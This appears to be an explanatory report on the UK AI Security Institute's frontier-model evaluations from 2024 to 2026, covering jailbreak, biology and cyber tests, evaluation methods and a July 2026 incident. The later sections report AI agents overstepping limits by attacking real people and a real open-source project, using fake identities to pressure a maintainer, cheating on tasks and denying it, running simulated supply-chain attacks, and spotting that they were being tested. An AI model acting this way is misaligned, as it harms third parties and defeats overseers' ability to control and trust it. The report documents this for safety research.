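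According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. That order has some merit, since most of the leading companies are American and would find shared rules harder to avoid than British ones. But it could mean a long wait, as Burnham was aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, and acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards sooner. In early December 2026 the government had no timetable for a bill, and the institute still needed a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

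## How did the institute's testing change after 2024?

### Publishing results and tools

Three months after the 2024 statement, the institute published much fuller results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). It had tested five language models already in public use, which it identified by colour instead of name. The paper included much that the institute's account of the 2023 trials had left out, such as human baselines and the number of attempts.

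The institute measured compliance (whether a model went along with a harmful request), correctness (whether an answer was right) and completion (whether the model finished a task). To check whether jailbroken answers were still correct, it asked the models harmless questions on similar subjects, with and without the jailbreak. Accuracy did not fall much, so jailbroken answers were probably about as good as ordinary ones. The attacks were basic, but all four models in this part of the study complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

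For chemistry and biology, the institute used more than 600 private questions written by experts. People with PhDs or relevant work experience also answered the questions, with web search and up to an hour for each, and most of the models did about as well as these human experts. Parts of the human baseline relied on few people, with only two experts answering each basic biology question.

Another language model marked the answers. It almost never passed an answer that a human marker had failed, but it was less reliable about partial credit. Its agreement with human markers was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human markers' agreement with each other was 0.8. This makes the finding that the Yellow model did worse than the experts less certain, because the gap arose largely from the marker judging more of the model's answers incomplete.

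The cyber tests were puzzles in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by getting past a security measure. The best models solved more than half of 83 puzzles meant for high school students but made little progress on 12 meant for university students. They did about as well on 10 new private puzzles, so they had probably not just memorised published solutions. In the agent tests, two models completed 20–40% of tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour. No model completed a task that would take an expert more than four hours.

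The institute ran these tests on Inspect, the software it released that spring. Inspect handles the steps most evaluations share: sending prompts, giving the model tools, holding multi-turn conversations and having another model mark the answers. In November 2024 the institute added dozens of ready-made tests, according to its blog. Two organisations that use the same software can run a test the same way, which makes their results easier to compare.

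### Tiers, baselines and elicitation

In February 2024, companies wanted to know how long the tests would take. The institute gave a general answer that October in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), which described a three-tier pilot system.

| Tier | What testers do | What triggers it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated tests across many subjects | The starting point | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
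| 2. Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | Tier 1 suggests a worrying advance on earlier models | 1–2 weeks |
| 3. Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | A large jump in ability, or worrying results in tier 2 | Several weeks |

The three tiers were an ideal the institute was working towards. A model that went through all three could take more than a month to test, a long time for a company about to launch a product. The institute considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but did not yet know how to define "similar". It also did not know how often tier 1 would miss a danger that the slower tests would have found.

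The institute compared scores with baselines from people or from other models. For the human baselines, it chose experts or non-experts depending on the danger, and had to decide how much time to give them, whether to let them use the internet and how to motivate them. For the model baselines, it regularly ran its tests on publicly available systems.

For elicitation, the institute reworded prompts, adjusted settings, gave the model software tools, trained it further and got round its safeguards. These methods can also make a model look better than it is. If testers try 50 prompts on the same 100 questions and report the best score, some of that score will be luck. The institute avoided this by using one set of tasks to find the best method and a separate set for the test.

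The institute admitted that it was still far from getting everything out of a model that a determined user could. In 2026 it reported on its blog that letting agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. Some earlier scores were therefore probably too low.

The institute also planned its tests before it received a model. Staff wrote down the background, the method, how they would score and analyse the results, and the kinds of claim they expected to make. They then had the plan and a draft report reviewed. Planning ahead saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder for testers to choose a flattering or alarming analysis after seeing the results. But the institute described this as an internal process, so outsiders could not compare a finished report with its plan.

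### What it asked of developers

In 2023 officials had settled for testing through a chat interface. The institute now considered much more access important for a good evaluation:

- a "helpful only" version of the model, which has not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, as well as the version the public would get
- the ability to turn safeguards on and off
- a way to train the model further
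- regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, including their test results

Access to both the helpful-only and public versions of a model lets testers assess its abilities separately from its safeguards. If a model refuses to answer a question about a toxin, testers cannot tell whether it knows the answer. They can find out with the helpful-only version, then use the public version to see how hard it is to get the same answer despite the safeguards. The institute also wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, and enough time to report back before release.

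The UK institute proposed retesting a model after major updates, new tools or outside discoveries that could make it more capable. This would partly address the Ada Lovelace Institute's concern that products change after a test, but the UK institute presented it as a more sophisticated approach for the future.

The UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release that autumn. They published the o1 results on 18 December 2024. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, o1 posed similar cyber risks to the model they compared it with, and was about as good as GPT-4o at technical subjects such as biology. It did worse than GPT-4o at general reasoning and coding, and had unusual problems with reliability and tool use. The tool problems matter for elicitation because a model that uses its tools badly can fail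 tasks it could otherwise solve.

### From safety to security

When the institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, the government said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. This ended the line of research that had led to the career advice trial. The change of direction had begun by October 2024, when the institute's societal impacts team was also looking at how AI could help criminals or destabilise society.

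The institute continued to study how AI affects ordinary users. Its blog lists later research on whether chatbots misinform voters, flatter users or admit to being AI when asked. On 4 December 2025, the journal *Science* published the institute's large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive. The study looked at people's responses, which the 2023 fake persona trial had not done.

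The institute's uplift research also became more rigorous. It was already running randomised trials in chemistry and biology in May 2024, and its 2026 cyber trial used the same basic design. For fraud and cybercrime, it developed a cheaper way to measure how text-based models could help in three complex scenarios.

### Harder tests for stronger models

In December 2025, the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brought together two years of testing. The report covers leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025, so readers could follow progress over several generations of models rather than rely on a snapshot like the one from May 2024.

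The institute's 2026 blog posts report that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. They also report that leading open models, which anyone can download, trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This gives governments and companies less time to prepare.

The institute had also moved beyond short puzzles to cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a series of steps. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the multi-step attacks.

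By December the institute had a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, and the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

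These results do not mean that either model could break into any company, because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the range's setup also gave the models a better starting position than intended. But Zorz notes that a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. Even with these reservations, models have improved greatly since May 2024, when the best ones struggled with puzzles for university students.

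### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, states that agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to accept it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

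The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, the institute found 19 actions that went beyond the task:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in about 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

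The institute had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It wanted them to be able to download tools, as a real attacker would, and had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to treat it as impossible within the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. The institute had not told them not to deceive people, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. It could not be certain whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

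The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The institute had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough.

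A second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported similar incidents of their own.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its testing. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designed the tests and their environments. It described this as the first phase of the work. The institute would now assume that a capable model might try to go beyond its task, and limit the possible damage in advance.

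### From what models can do to what they tend to do

Tests of ability measure whether a model can carry out an attack when asked, but the incident raised the question of whether a model would attack someone without being asked. The institute had been interested in this question since the insider trading demonstration of 2023. In 2025 and 2026 it tested several models for misalignment, including whether they would sabotage AI safety research.

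The two kinds of test also affect each other. A week before the incident, the institute reported that all five models it had examined for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that takes a forbidden shortcut can earn a score for a skill it does not have. The cheating is also evidence of how the model may behave when it gets stuck on real work.

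After the incident, the institute needed a safe way to test whether a new model would do the same thing. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave it cyber tests in which other language models simulated everything the model could see and do (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The model could try to attack an outside project without reaching a real one. The institute again turned off the filters to see what the model would attempt without them.

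Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German consultancy ctsd. That is roughly in line with July's result, when GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35 runs, but the tests were different and one case is very little evidence. Comparing the models is more useful than either figure alone, because the newer model was more capable and more likely to misuse its abilities under these conditions.

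Agents can also find clues that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. In 2026, according to the institute's blog, one agent identified the institute by name from inside a test environment.

### Looking inside the companies

A model that takes unsanctioned action can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally, before any release decision. By July 2026, according to its blog, the institute was attacking AI companies' internal monitoring systems to find their weaknesses. These systems watch what AI agents do inside a company and are meant to catch harmful actions. That December, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests indicated that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening.

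On 12 October the institute published proposals for technical best practice in developing frontier models. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described them as guidance on problems that companies face while training and evaluating their models. The institute set out the practices it considered most urgent and how it would develop them with industry and others. Eleven days later it published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked a real project, with lessons for how developers and testers oversee their models.
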